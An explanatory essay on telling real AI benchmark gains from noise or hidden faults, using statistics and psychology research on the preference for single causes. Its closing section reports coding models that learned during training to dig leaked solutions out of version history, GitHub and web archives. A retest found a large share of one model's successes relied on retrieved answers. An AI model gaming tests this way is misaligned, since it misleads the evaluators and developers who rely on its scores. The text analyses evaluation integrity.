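# One Cause or Many: Explaining Sudden Capability Gains in AI Evaluations

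## What counts as a sudden gain, and what counts as one cause

A jump is a rise in AI test scores far larger than expected from the earlier trend and random variation. One change, possibly unreported, may account for most of it, or several changes may have added up, none of them large enough alone. If a new training method caused most of the jump, other developers can copy it and hope for a similar rise. A leaked answer key could also be the single cause, in which case the models' ability did not improve.

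Researchers call these tests benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), recalls two that changed the course of the field. In 1987, a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that the best AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods, and funding dried up. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network classified the pictures in the ImageNet benchmark far better than other programs, and interest returned.

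Marking is mostly automated. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a program finds the chosen letter in the model's reply. On a coding benchmark, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. A second model often judges open-ended answers. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line, the score depends on the result, not on the agent's own report. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Each task usually earns 1 or 0, and the score is the average, so 300 correct answers out of 500 make 60%. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies tools, manages memory and passes on the answers.

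### Four comparisons

A jump is always a difference between two scores, and what separates the two decides where to look for a cause.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints from one training run shows how the score changed as the model learned. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next even late in training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found a range of 1.7 points on a set of science questions over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more within one run also tended to vary more between these runs, so the fluctuation within a run is a guide to the variation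 between runs that doesn't require training more models.

Developers also compare models of different sizes, and extrapolate from small ones to large ones. An emergent ability is a jump between model sizes, because the smaller models lack it and the larger ones have it even though the extrapolation did not predict it. When Heineman and colleagues forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from much smaller ones, the forecasts tended to be less accurate on benchmarks where the large model's own score fluctuated more (a correlation of 0.65). If a large model beats its forecast by less than its score fluctuates, the difference does not count as a jump.

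Newspapers report the comparison between successive model releases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the company publishes results on a range of benchmarks with each new model. A long series of such results can show a trend break, a date at which the pace or level of progress changes.

Finally, the same model can be tested on the same benchmark under different conditions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

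A sudden gain between model releases is harder to explain than one between checkpoints, where only the training differs, or between setups, where only the test differs. Between releases, the data, model size, training methods and harness can all change at once, and outsiders seldom get a full list of the changes.

### Deciding that a rise needs explaining

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the test-writers might have used. The score then has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the one that the whole pool would give. With p for the share correct and n for the number of questions:

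SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

If two independent runs each draw their own questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 points. By the usual convention, a difference counts as more than chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens by chance alone one time in twenty. Here that threshold is about 6 points, so a rise from 60% to 64% would not qualify.

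Most real comparisons are more precise, because both models answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so part of the random error from the choice of questions cancels. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference on shared questions is about that of a single score. In the example, this brings the standard error back down to 2.2 points and the threshold to a little over 4.

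Luck affects a benchmark score in two ways, though. The test-writers might have chosen other questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently, since it picks its words partly at random. Repeated runs average out the luck in the answers but not the luck in the choice of questions, which matters if the claim is that the model got better at programming rather than only that its score on this benchmark went up. Wang shows how much averaging can help, using two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One stayed ahead of the other on SWE-bench Verified at every step. When each run answered the shared questions once, the lead was 1.7 standard errors, which is below the threshold. Averaged over five consecutive checkpoints, the lead was 3.5 standard errors.

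Chance variation is much larger on a short test. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), often used to test models that reason at length, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. At 30% correct, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points. Even if both scores come from the same questions, a rise would have to reach about 16 points, or five questions, to be clearly more than chance, and the formula is only approximate for so few questions.

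In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scores move when the model stays the same. They reran nine small open models with different random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random choice of words. They report standard deviations (the typical distance of a run from the average) of 5 to 15 points in the text, but their results table shows smaller ones, from 0 to about 9 on AIME 2024. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how freely a model varies its wording, moved average scores by up to 15 points. Instruction-tuned models did worse without the prompt format they were trained on. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and another's by 6. Hardware does not explain all of that difference, because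 with ten seeds per cluster, the best and worst of five identical clusters would still differ by about four or five points.

They then retested published methods under uniform conditions. OpenRS, a recipe for reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers), was reported to produce gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests. In the retest, its three models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME 2024, against 28.7 for the model they started from, and none of the differences was significant. DeepScaleR, trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, scored 37.0. That put it more than three standard errors ahead, counting only the variation between seeds, and it also led by 8 points on the 2025 exam. Luck and test conditions are enough to explain the OpenRS gains, so of the two, only DeepScaleR's improvement raises the question of one cause or several.

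Coding agents' scores vary less, partly because their benchmarks have more tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model repeat itself, did not help, because rounding errors and how the server groups requests still vary. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or fragments of words) before one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. In the first run, the model assumed a file location, put its patch in the wrong place and failed,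 while in the second it searched more widely and solved the task.

From such figures one can work out how many runs a claim needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points when runs have a standard deviation of σ, each model needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs. With σ at 1.5, the median in the study, that means 9 runs for a gain of 2 points, 36 for a gain of 1 point, and a single run for a gain of 10. So a lead of 2 or 3 points between releases, one run each, may be nothing at all, while a ten-point rise on a benchmark of this length is very unlikely to be run-to-run luck.

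Other work from 2026 gives similar or worse figures. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) puts the run-to-run noise of coding agents at 0.87 to 4.00 points, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 full runs of one setup on 95 tool-use tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That standard deviation is higher than expected. The formula above gives 4.7 points for 95 independent tasks, and reruns on the same tasks should vary less than that because the choice of tasks adds no variation. With only 23 runs, the excess may be chance, but it suggests that something raised or lowered the scores on many tasks together within a run. One possible source is the judge, a language model that drew up new marking criteria each time.

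A total score can also stay steady while many individual results change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), judging the same answers a second time moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test items flipped between pass and fail over five identical runs. Anyone looking for a jump's cause in the questions that went from wrong to right therefore needs repeated runs first, to tell real changes from random ones.

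A jump has to exceed the trend as well as the noise. If earlier releases gained 5 points each, a rise of 12 is 7 points more than the trend predicts, and the error in that prediction adds to the error in the score. People also tend to identify jumps afterwards, on whichever benchmark rose most. Among twenty independent benchmarks with no real change, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" rise is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

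### How many causes there are depends on the description

Even when a rise is real, its causes are hard to count because the number depends on how finely they are divided. A historian of the field counts "reinforcement learning" as one cause, while an engineer counts dozens of changes. Hochlehnert and colleagues name eight recent reinforcement learning algorithms and also cite work on the amount of data, the order of problems, and the design of the reward.

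A hypothetical release gains 12 points, but would have gained only 2 without its reinforcement-learning stage. Counted as one change, that stage accounts for most of the jump. But the stage consists of five changes worth two points each, so no single change accounts for most of the jump if they are counted separately. These two accounts are compatible, unlike the "several incompatible idealizations" that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, remarks one phenomenon may admit in deep-learning theory. People can still argue over them for a long time without noticing that one account counts whole training stages and the other counts the changes within a stage.

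The question is still meaningful, but the candidate changes have to be listed before they are counted, and each should be something an experimenter could remove on its own while holding the rest fixed (an ablation). The named cause should also help predict results. "Better training" could be given as the cause of any jump, so it explains none. "Reinforcement learning" is more specific, but in retests, most of the reinforcement-learning variants built on a distilled DeepSeek model showed no meaningful gain, while the same broad method produced significant gains in the Qwen2.5 Math models. Anyone who names reinforcement learning as the single cause of a jump still has to account for the recipe and the starting model.

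### In the model or in the test, reported or hidden

A sudden gain can come from the model, if training has changed what it can do, or from the test, if the conditions or scoring have changed but the model hasn't. The natural way to check is to run the old model under the new conditions and the new model under the old ones.

It is not always clear whether a cause lies in the model or in the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that used one Claude model, one harness and one set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and the most generous settings. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra headroom mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before, because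 approaches that needed a lot of memory now worked. Computing resources are part of the test, but their effect depends on the model, because some models begin by installing large software libraries while others write lean code from scratch and benefit less from extra memory. Leaked answers are also hard to classify, because those that enter through the training data change the model but may improve its score only on the leaked test.

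Whether a sudden gain has a single cause is also a separate question from whether the cause is hidden. The resource limit in Anthropic's experiment was a single cause, and it was fully reported. *Dating the Model* (2026) documents a hidden cause. Some systems silently insert the current date into the instructions that a model receives, and the date affects the results. There can also be many hidden causes at once. Epoch AI observes that many small settings seem not to matter in isolation but "can add up quickly" over the whole chain from prompt to server. Finding one undisclosed change is therefore weak evidence that it was the only one.

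The mechanisms that can produce a jump are few enough to name:

- Answers can leak, into the training data or into the place where the model takes the test, and a weekend jump at the AI company Poolside belongs under this heading.
- Testers can change the conditions, for instance with a better harness, more tools or more computing time.
- Developers can prepare a model for the format and style of a particular benchmark, so that its score runs ahead of its general ability.
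- A scoring rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer can turn steady improvement into a step.
- A model can learn abruptly, with a long flat stretch in training and then a steep rise.
- The pace of progress itself can change, which appears as a bend in the trend across releases.
- Two changes can interact, so that together they do what neither does alone.

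## When one cause is more probable than many, and why people favour it anyway

Several of these mechanisms can often explain the same jump, so an investigator has to weigh them against each other. That takes two pieces of information: how common each explanation is to begin with, and how often it would lead to a jump of the observed size. Bayes' rule combines them, most simply as odds:

P(one | jump) / P(many | jump) = [P(one) / P(many)] × [P(jump | one) / P(jump | many)]

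Here "one" stands for a single cause, "many" for several, and the vertical bar for "given". The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which compare how often the two situations occur. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often each would produce such a jump.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, illustrate the rule with a plane crash. Suppose each mechanical failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both failed, which has a 1 in a million chance if the two failures are independent. Both explanations would make a crash certain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the landing system. Now suppose black smoke came out of the engine before the crash. If smoke and a crash would accompany a landing-system failure only once in 10,000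 times, but would always accompany the double failure, the odds become 10 to 1 for the double failure.

The landing system explanation started with a lead of 1,000 to 1 because the other two failures had to coincide by luck. Developers change AI models on purpose, and a new release usually includes several changes at once. So the most familiar argument for a single cause, that two rare things seldom happen together, has little force here. It may still be rare for ordinary changes to add up to a large gain, and how rare depends on how large the gain is.

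### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 2% of benchmark runs contain a hidden fault, such as an answer file left where the model can read it. In those runs, the total gain over the previous model is at least 10 points with probability 0.7, at least 20 with probability 0.5, and at least 30 with probability 0.3. In the other 98%, the gain is the sum of the effects of five independent changes to the model. Each change adds 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so some lower the score.

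The five changes together add 5 points on average. Because the variances of independent effects add up, the standard deviation of the total is √5 × 3, or about 6.7 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, a gain of 20 points is (20 − 5)/6.7 = 2.24 standard deviations above the average, and the total reaches that level 1.27% of the time. Multiplying each probability by how common its situation is gives the odds:

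| Gain | Fault | Five changes, no fault | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 10 points | 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 | 0.98 × 0.228 = 0.223 | about 16 to 1 for many causes |
| at least 20 points | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.98 × 0.0127 = 0.0124 | about 1.2 to 1 for many causes |
| at least 30 points | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 0.98 × 0.000097 = 0.000095 | about 60 to 1 for the fault |

As the size of the jump increases from 10 to 30 points, its probability falls by a little more than half under the fault, but by a factor of more than 2,000 under the five changes. The size of a jump is therefore evidence about its cause, even before anyone has looked at the model or the test.

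The result depends heavily on the base rate of faults. If 10% of runs had the fault instead of 2%, the odds at 20 points would be more than 4 to 1 in favour of the fault. Outsiders probably know less about the base rate than about anything else in the calculation.

The table is also easy to misuse. It gives the share of runs with the fault among all runs that gain 20 points *or more*, but someone who has measured a gain of 20 points knows that it was not 30 or 40. If the fault's gains are spread evenly between 10 and 30 points, each single point in that range has a probability of 2%, against about 0.5% for a gain of 20 from the five changes. Multiplying these by 0.02 and 0.98 gives odds of 12 to 1 for many causes, and the odds don't become even until about 26 points. Using the table for a 20-point gain makes a fault look more probable than it is, because most faulty runs that gain at least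 20 points gain more than 30.

### What happens if the changes are related

The five changes were independent, which is convenient for the arithmetic but not obviously true of real models. Better training data, for instance, might make a new reward scheme and a longer training run both work better than usual. Suppose the effects of any two changes have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total is then

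5 × 9 + 20 × 0.5 × 9 = 135,

where the 20 counts each pair of changes twice. The standard deviation rises from 6.7 to 11.6 points, although the average gain is still 5. A total of at least 20 points now occurs 9.8% of the time, and the odds at that level go from nearly even to nearly 10 to 1 for many causes. Even at 30 points, many causes now lead by about 2.5 to 1, where they had been behind by 60 to 1.

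When several things are moderately correlated, they tend to go right or wrong together. Anyone who rejects a many-cause explanation because "five things can't all have gone right at once" is assuming that the five things are independent.

But something must cause the correlation. If one shared influence, such as the better data, causes all of it, that influence accounts on average for 12.5 of the 15 points by which a 20-point gain exceeds the expected 5. Whether to call this one cause or five depends on how finely one counts, as with a training stage and its parts, and not on the odds.

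The example also assumes that effects simply add up, which fails if two changes interact.

### Light and heavy tails

The result also depends on the bell curve. Under it, five independent changes are most likely to gain 20 points in total by adding 4 each, which is one standard deviation above their average of 1. For one change to account for all of the unexpected gain while the others add 1 point each, it would have to add 16 points, five standard deviations above average. That split is about 22,000 times less probable than the even one.

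A bell curve has light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off very quickly. When terms come from a light-tailed distribution, a large total usually comes from many moderately large terms. The textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) calls this the conspiracy principle. For example, two people whose heights add up to four metres are probably both very tall.

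Wealth behaves differently because it has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. If two people own 200 million dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it and the other has an ordinary amount. With heavy tails, a large total usually comes from one huge term. The same textbook calls this the catastrophe principle. For a high enough threshold, the chance that n independent terms add up to more than the threshold is roughly n times the chance that a given term exceeds it alone.

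Suppose the probability that a change adds more than x points is 1/x², for any x above 1. It then adds more than 10 points one time in 100 and more than 20 points one time in 400. If two such changes add up to 20 points, a split of 19 and 1 is about 146 times as probable as a split of 10 and 10. If the two changes instead follow the bell curve from the worked example, the even split is about 8,000 times as probable.

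A single cause can be the better explanation of a jump even if nothing was hidden and nothing went wrong, because one of the ordinary changes may have worked far better than such changes usually do. How plausible that is depends on how the effects of training changes are distributed, which a long list of ablation results could show if it included the failures. A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so the distribution can't have a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense, but it could still look heavy-tailed over a range of 0 to 30 points. Retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues found three negligible gains from OpenRS and a large one from DeepScaleR. This looks like a heavy tail, but four results are compatible with almost any distribution.

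### Why a vague single cause gets no credit for simplicity

"They must have had a breakthrough" sounds simpler than a list of five changes because it names only one cause. But it fits nearly any score, as "better training" does, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much that weakens the explanation.

Suppose the measured gain is 20 points with a standard error of 2, and that a breakthrough could have added anything from 0 to 50 points with equal probability. Its likelihood is an average over all the true gains g that it allows:

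P(jump | breakthrough) = ∫ P(jump | g) P(g | breakthrough) dg.

If the true gain was exactly 20, the probability of the measured result is about 0.20 per point. Averaged over the whole range from 0 to 50, it is 0.02, because most gains in that range fit the result badly. The ratio between the two, here one tenth, is the Bayesian Occam factor, which penalises an explanation for allowing many results that did not occur.

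Suppose an auditor had counted the leaked questions before anyone saw the score, and had used the count to predict a gain of between 18 and 22 points. The average probability over that range is 0.17. This one measurement therefore raises the odds of the leak relative to the breakthrough by a factor of 8.5, although both are single causes. It would not do so if the auditor had chosen the range after seeing the score.

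The number of causes doesn't appear in this calculation. An explanation based on five changes with well-known effects can give a narrower prediction than one based on a single change of unknown size, and it then receives a smaller penalty. If the five effects can take any value that the jump requires, the penalty is as large as it is for the breakthrough. The Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut for fitted trends, approximates the penalty by adding a term for each adjustable number in the model.

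### How much evidence people want before they accept two causes

In 1993, the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy as a better explanation than the combination of mononucleosis, giving up exercise and a virus. They may have preferred pregnancy because it is a single cause or, as Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, only because they know three things together are usually less probable than one.

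Lombrozo used invented diseases to separate simplicity from probability. An alien has two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both, and two other diseases each cause one of them. When she gave students no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation, which is reasonable if all three are about equally rare.

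She then told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between groups of 18. In one group, the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, but 67% of students still chose the single disease. In another, the pair was ten times as probable, and 39% chose the single disease. If students had chosen each explanation in proportion to its probability, 33% and 9% would have chosen the single disease.

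The students' choices moved with the odds about as much as they should have, but with a constant bias towards the single disease. Lombrozo estimates that the group behaved as if the odds favoured the single disease about 4 times more than they did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. This is a group estimate, so all the students may have leaned somewhat towards one cause, or some may have leaned very heavily. In the worked example, the odds for gains of at least 20 points are 1.2 to 1 in favour of many causes. Someone with the same bias would treat them as about 3 to 1 in favour of the fault.

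Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain why the students favoured a single cause. More than two thirds of them solved a problem that required multiplying two probabilities, and those who solved it were hardly more likely to choose the pair of causes. About half of the students said they had based their choice on probability, and that share was much the same whatever the odds were.

In a third experiment, 108 students learned how common each disease was by watching groups of aliens on a screen, each marked as having the disease or not, instead of reading the frequencies. They saw 75 aliens for each disease, and the single disease affected 5 of them, or 7%. The students then explained an alien's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on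 average, and the others estimated 8%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not significant on its own, but the difference was clear when the two groups were combined. The students who overestimated the single disease did not misjudge how common the other two were.

Lombrozo concluded that the choice had probably distorted the memory, rather than the reverse, because the error appeared only where the single disease was improbable. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) later tested this by varying whether people explained or estimated first. It also reports that committing to a simple but less likely explanation distorts people's memory of what they saw. If engineers do the same, a team that wrongly blames a leak for one jump will remember leaks as more common than they were, and will start with a less accurate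 base rate when it tries to explain the next jump.

### Whether better numbers help

Lombrozo's last experiment suggests a partial remedy. She told some students how many aliens had each pair of diseases, so they didn't have to work it out. When the odds favoured the pair by 3 to 2, only 17% of these students chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had received only the separate frequencies. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect. In that group 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%.

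People sometimes still favour a single cause when they are given the relevant probabilities. In Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, 233 adults learned both how common each explanation was and how often it would produce the symptoms, which is everything Bayes' rule needs for the comparison. On a 100-point scale, they still rated the single disease 13 points more probable than those numbers justified. Among another 233 adults, who had to estimate the numbers themselves, the excess was about 28 points. For ratings of how *satisfying* the explanation was, the excess was similar whether people had the numbers (24 points) or not (28 points). Some of the appeal of a single cause therefore seems unrelated to how probable people think it is.

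For benchmark jumps, the equivalent of telling people about the pair would be a record of how often ordinary releases, with all their changes combined, gained 10 or 20 points. If people see only the average effect of each change, they still have to judge the combined effect by intuition.

### Which causes people count

So far "simple" has meant "having fewer causes", but people seem to count only the causes that are left unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo told participants about two diseases that produced an alien's symptoms only when they occurred together. The two could arise separately, or a third disease could cause both. The explanation with the third disease had three causes, only one of them unexplained, while the explanation without it had two, both unexplained. Of the participants given this case, 83% chose the explanation with three causes. In a second version, one disease caused the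 symptoms and another could have caused that disease, so both explanations had one unexplained cause. Participants then split about evenly, with 44% choosing the longer explanation.

Only 36 participants remained in that experiment after nearly half failed checks on whether they had read the instructions. A larger experiment with 291 participants had a similar result. Its participants first watched a sample of 120 aliens with various combinations of diseases, and their choices then implied a starting probability of 69% for the explanation with one unexplained cause. The bias appeared only where the sample did not already favour that explanation.

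"A new data centre let them train a larger model for longer on more data" may feel like a single cause, but it lists three changes. They are correlated, like the changes in the worked example, where one shared influence produced most of the surprise. The story may be right, but the data centre explains the gain only through those three changes, and we still wouldn't know which of them mattered.

People also tend to leave out the causes that an explanation says were absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, use an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems. Worn gears cause the first and a winding malfunction causes the second. If each defect occurs in 20% of clocks, independently, then

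- spring-plugs and nothing else: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%
- gears and winding but no spring-plugs: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

and the single defect is favoured 4 to 1. If each occurs in 80% of clocks, the two percentages swap places and the odds are 4 to 1 for the pair. A clock with only one defect is now unusual, because two common defects have to be missing.

Most people did not follow this reversal. The first study had 291 online participants, and its wording specified which defects were absent. When judging what had caused the problems, participants on average favoured the single defect even when defects were common. Of those whose answers could show a pattern, 43% favoured the single defect in both situations, while 14% correctly switched to the pair when defects were common.

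The same mistake can occur in data that look lenient. Lombrozo calculated her odds without assuming that an alien with the single disease was free of the other two. In the group where the pair was ten times as probable, more than four in five aliens had each of those other diseases. If "the single disease" means that disease and no other, the odds in that group favoured the pair by about 290 to 1. Even so, 39% of the students chose the single disease.

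Releases of AI models are more like the clocks with common defects. Changes to data, training and harness are routine, so if the leak alone caused the gain, several common contributors must have had no effect. That may be true, but it is a large assumption, and easy to miss when only the leak is mentioned.

Leaving absent causes out of an explanation is often sensible. As Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note, someone who explains that Alice fetched a glass of water because she was thirsty doesn't add that she was not watering plants or putting out a fire. The list would never end, and when causes are rare, ignoring the absent ones usually still leads to the right choice.

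Their third study found a way to make people consider the absences. It had 302 participants and used three machines that drew electricity. When a machine could be on or off, participants favoured the single machine by 2.5 on a scale from −5 to 5 if machines were rarely on, and favoured the pair by only 0.9 if machines were usually on. When "off" became "low-power mode", which drew a little electricity, they favoured the single machine by 2.2 in the first case and the pair by 1.9 in the second, almost the full reversal that the probabilities justify. Similarly, "the new harness made no difference" could become "the new model scores the same with the old harness", which is harder to overlook and can be tested.

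### When the preference weakens or reverses

People sometimes prefer more causes to fewer. Johnson and colleagues argue that people use two opposing rules of thumb, by which simpler explanations seem more common and more complex ones seem to fit the evidence better. In their first study, one group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or two, and favoured one by 2.2 on a scale from −5 to 5. Another group judged whether an elf with one disease or an elf with two was more likely to show both symptoms, and favoured two by 1.4.

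The second finding is less secure. In 2022, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people thought the *single* disease was more likely to produce both symptoms. In a follow-up, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo obtained both results and traced the difference partly to wording that gave different impressions of whether one disease's symptoms tend to appear together.

Uncertainty about effects also weakens the preference. In Johnson and colleagues' second study, participants favoured the single disease by 3.8 points on a scale of the same width when diseases always caused their symptoms. The preference fell to between 2.5 and 3.0 when diseases caused symptoms only some of the time, with the numbers chosen to keep both explanations equally good. The preference also varies by subject. With uncertain effects, people favoured a single cause by 2.2 points for physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, 1.8 for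 artifacts such as robots and clocks, and 1.2 for social systems such as volleyball teams. An AI model being tested is presumably closest to an artifact with uncertain effects, so these results would suggest a weaker preference than the alien diseases do, but still a clear one.

The structure of the problem can reverse the preference for one cause. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when two separate effects could be explained by either one cause or two. It was modest when a single effect needed either one cause or two acting together. When either of two causes would have been enough to produce a single effect, people preferred to name both.

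Other studies have also found a preference for complexity, although they measure different things. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's review lists two papers by Zemla and colleagues. The 2017 paper found a preference for complex explanations. The 2023 paper had mixed results, in which describing the mechanism weakened the preference for simplicity or strengthened the one for complexity. Three papers that used people's own ratings of simplicity, including one by Liquin and Lombrozo, most often found that people preferred complexity. Earlier work by Johnson, Jin and Keil found that people fitting a curve to a scatter of points choose curves that are too complicated, and believe those curves fit more closely even when they don't. Someone who accepts too few causes for a jump might therefore also see too many bends in a trend line.

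All of these experiments used everyday or invented cases rather than benchmark scores, and most participants were students or people recruited online. The participants closest to AI researchers were 20 computer science graduate students in a 1994 study by Lagnado. They chose whichever explanation was more probable, whether that was a single disease or a pair. But each student saw the same problem several times with different probabilities, which made the purpose of the test fairly obvious, and Lombrozo considers this a serious flaw.

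It is also unclear which experimental case a benchmark jump resembles. A rise on one benchmark is a single effect that several changes can contribute to, and people's preference for one cause was modest or reversed when they were explaining a single effect. A model that improves on ten benchmarks at once looks more like Treda with her two symptoms, and people may be quickest to settle on one cause in that case.

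## Leaked answers as the hidden cause

In May 2026, the AI company Poolside reported that a version of its Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend during a training run, reaching about 64% (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*). SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 public coding tasks from real software projects. The model started at about 44% if the 20% means percentage points, or about 53% if it means a proportional increase. The new score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

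The engineers suspected a fault because scores on other benchmarks had not risen by a similar amount. Training that made the model a much better programmer should also have helped it fix bugs in those benchmarks, whereas a leaked answer helps only on its own question. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other coding benchmarks would stay flat one time in twenty after a real improvement of this size, and one time in two after a leak. Seeing flat scores would then multiply the odds of a leak, relative to a real improvement, by ten. But flat scores are also evidence for any other cause that affects a single benchmark, such as practice in its format, so the engineers still had to look at what the model had done.

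They read transcripts, the step-by-step records of the model's work on each task. A task in SWE-Bench Pro starts from a copy of a project from just before its programmers made a certain change, and the model has to write that change itself. Each copy came with the project's version history, which records every edit to the code. Nobody had removed the later edits, so the answer was already in the model's working folder. In the transcripts, the model searched the history for edits related to its task, found the real solution and read it.

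Adams and colleagues found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in other benchmarks in the same family. If Poolside had compared only benchmarks with this leak, several scores might have risen together, and the gain would have looked much more like a real improvement.

The leak doesn't explain the timing, though. Users of SWE-Bench Pro had reported it the year before, so the answers were as easy to reach on Monday, before the jump, as on Friday, after it. The model must have changed too. Most likely, reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing tests, and it learned to look up solutions because doing so helped it pass more often. In that case, the jump required both the leak and the training.

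### Why closing one leak exposed others

Poolside deleted the later edits from the history and kept reading transcripts. The model then looked for the project's public page on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code. Blocking GitHub worked fairly well for this family of benchmarks but was awkward because the benchmark software downloads components from there and programmers have good reasons to read other projects' code. The model also tried web archives, another code-hosting site and the registries that distribute finished software packages, though not all of these attempts succeeded.

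Deleting the history removed one copy of each answer, but the projects were public, so any model with internet access could still find other copies. The deletion also did not change what training had rewarded. There were at least four routes to the answers, but the model's habit of looking for published solutions is a more useful explanation than any single route, since it implies that the model will find another route when one is blocked.

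Adams and colleagues give no score for the run after the first repair. The history was clearly one source of answers, but how much of the 20% came from it is unknown.

Some searches were also hard to classify. On a task that involved tracing rays of light to draw a picture, the model found a small program of the same kind on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues were unwilling to call this cheating, because programmers normally recognise when a new problem resembles a solved one. They also added an instruction not to copy known solutions, which reduced the behaviour in a version of the model that was especially prone to it but did not stop it.

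Other testers have encountered the same leaks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, hid the version history and blocked GitHub in its own tests. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that these fixes may be incomplete because more capable models may find other ways to get the answers.

### Using an answer and depending on it

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried to measure how much such leaks matter. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's 2026 audit of 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. An AI agent reviewed each task and transcript without seeing whether the solution had passed. It judged that Claude had retrieved the known solution in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a coding model, Composer, that competes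 with Anthropic's Claude models, and it recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench.

Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment, with no version history and almost no internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The audit is harder to dismiss as marketing because Cursor's own model, Composer, dropped more than its competitor's.

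At first sight, 63% and a fall of 14 points don't fit together. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 successes. About 401 of them used a retrieved solution and 236 did not. Discarding every retrieved success would leave

236/731 ≈ 32%.

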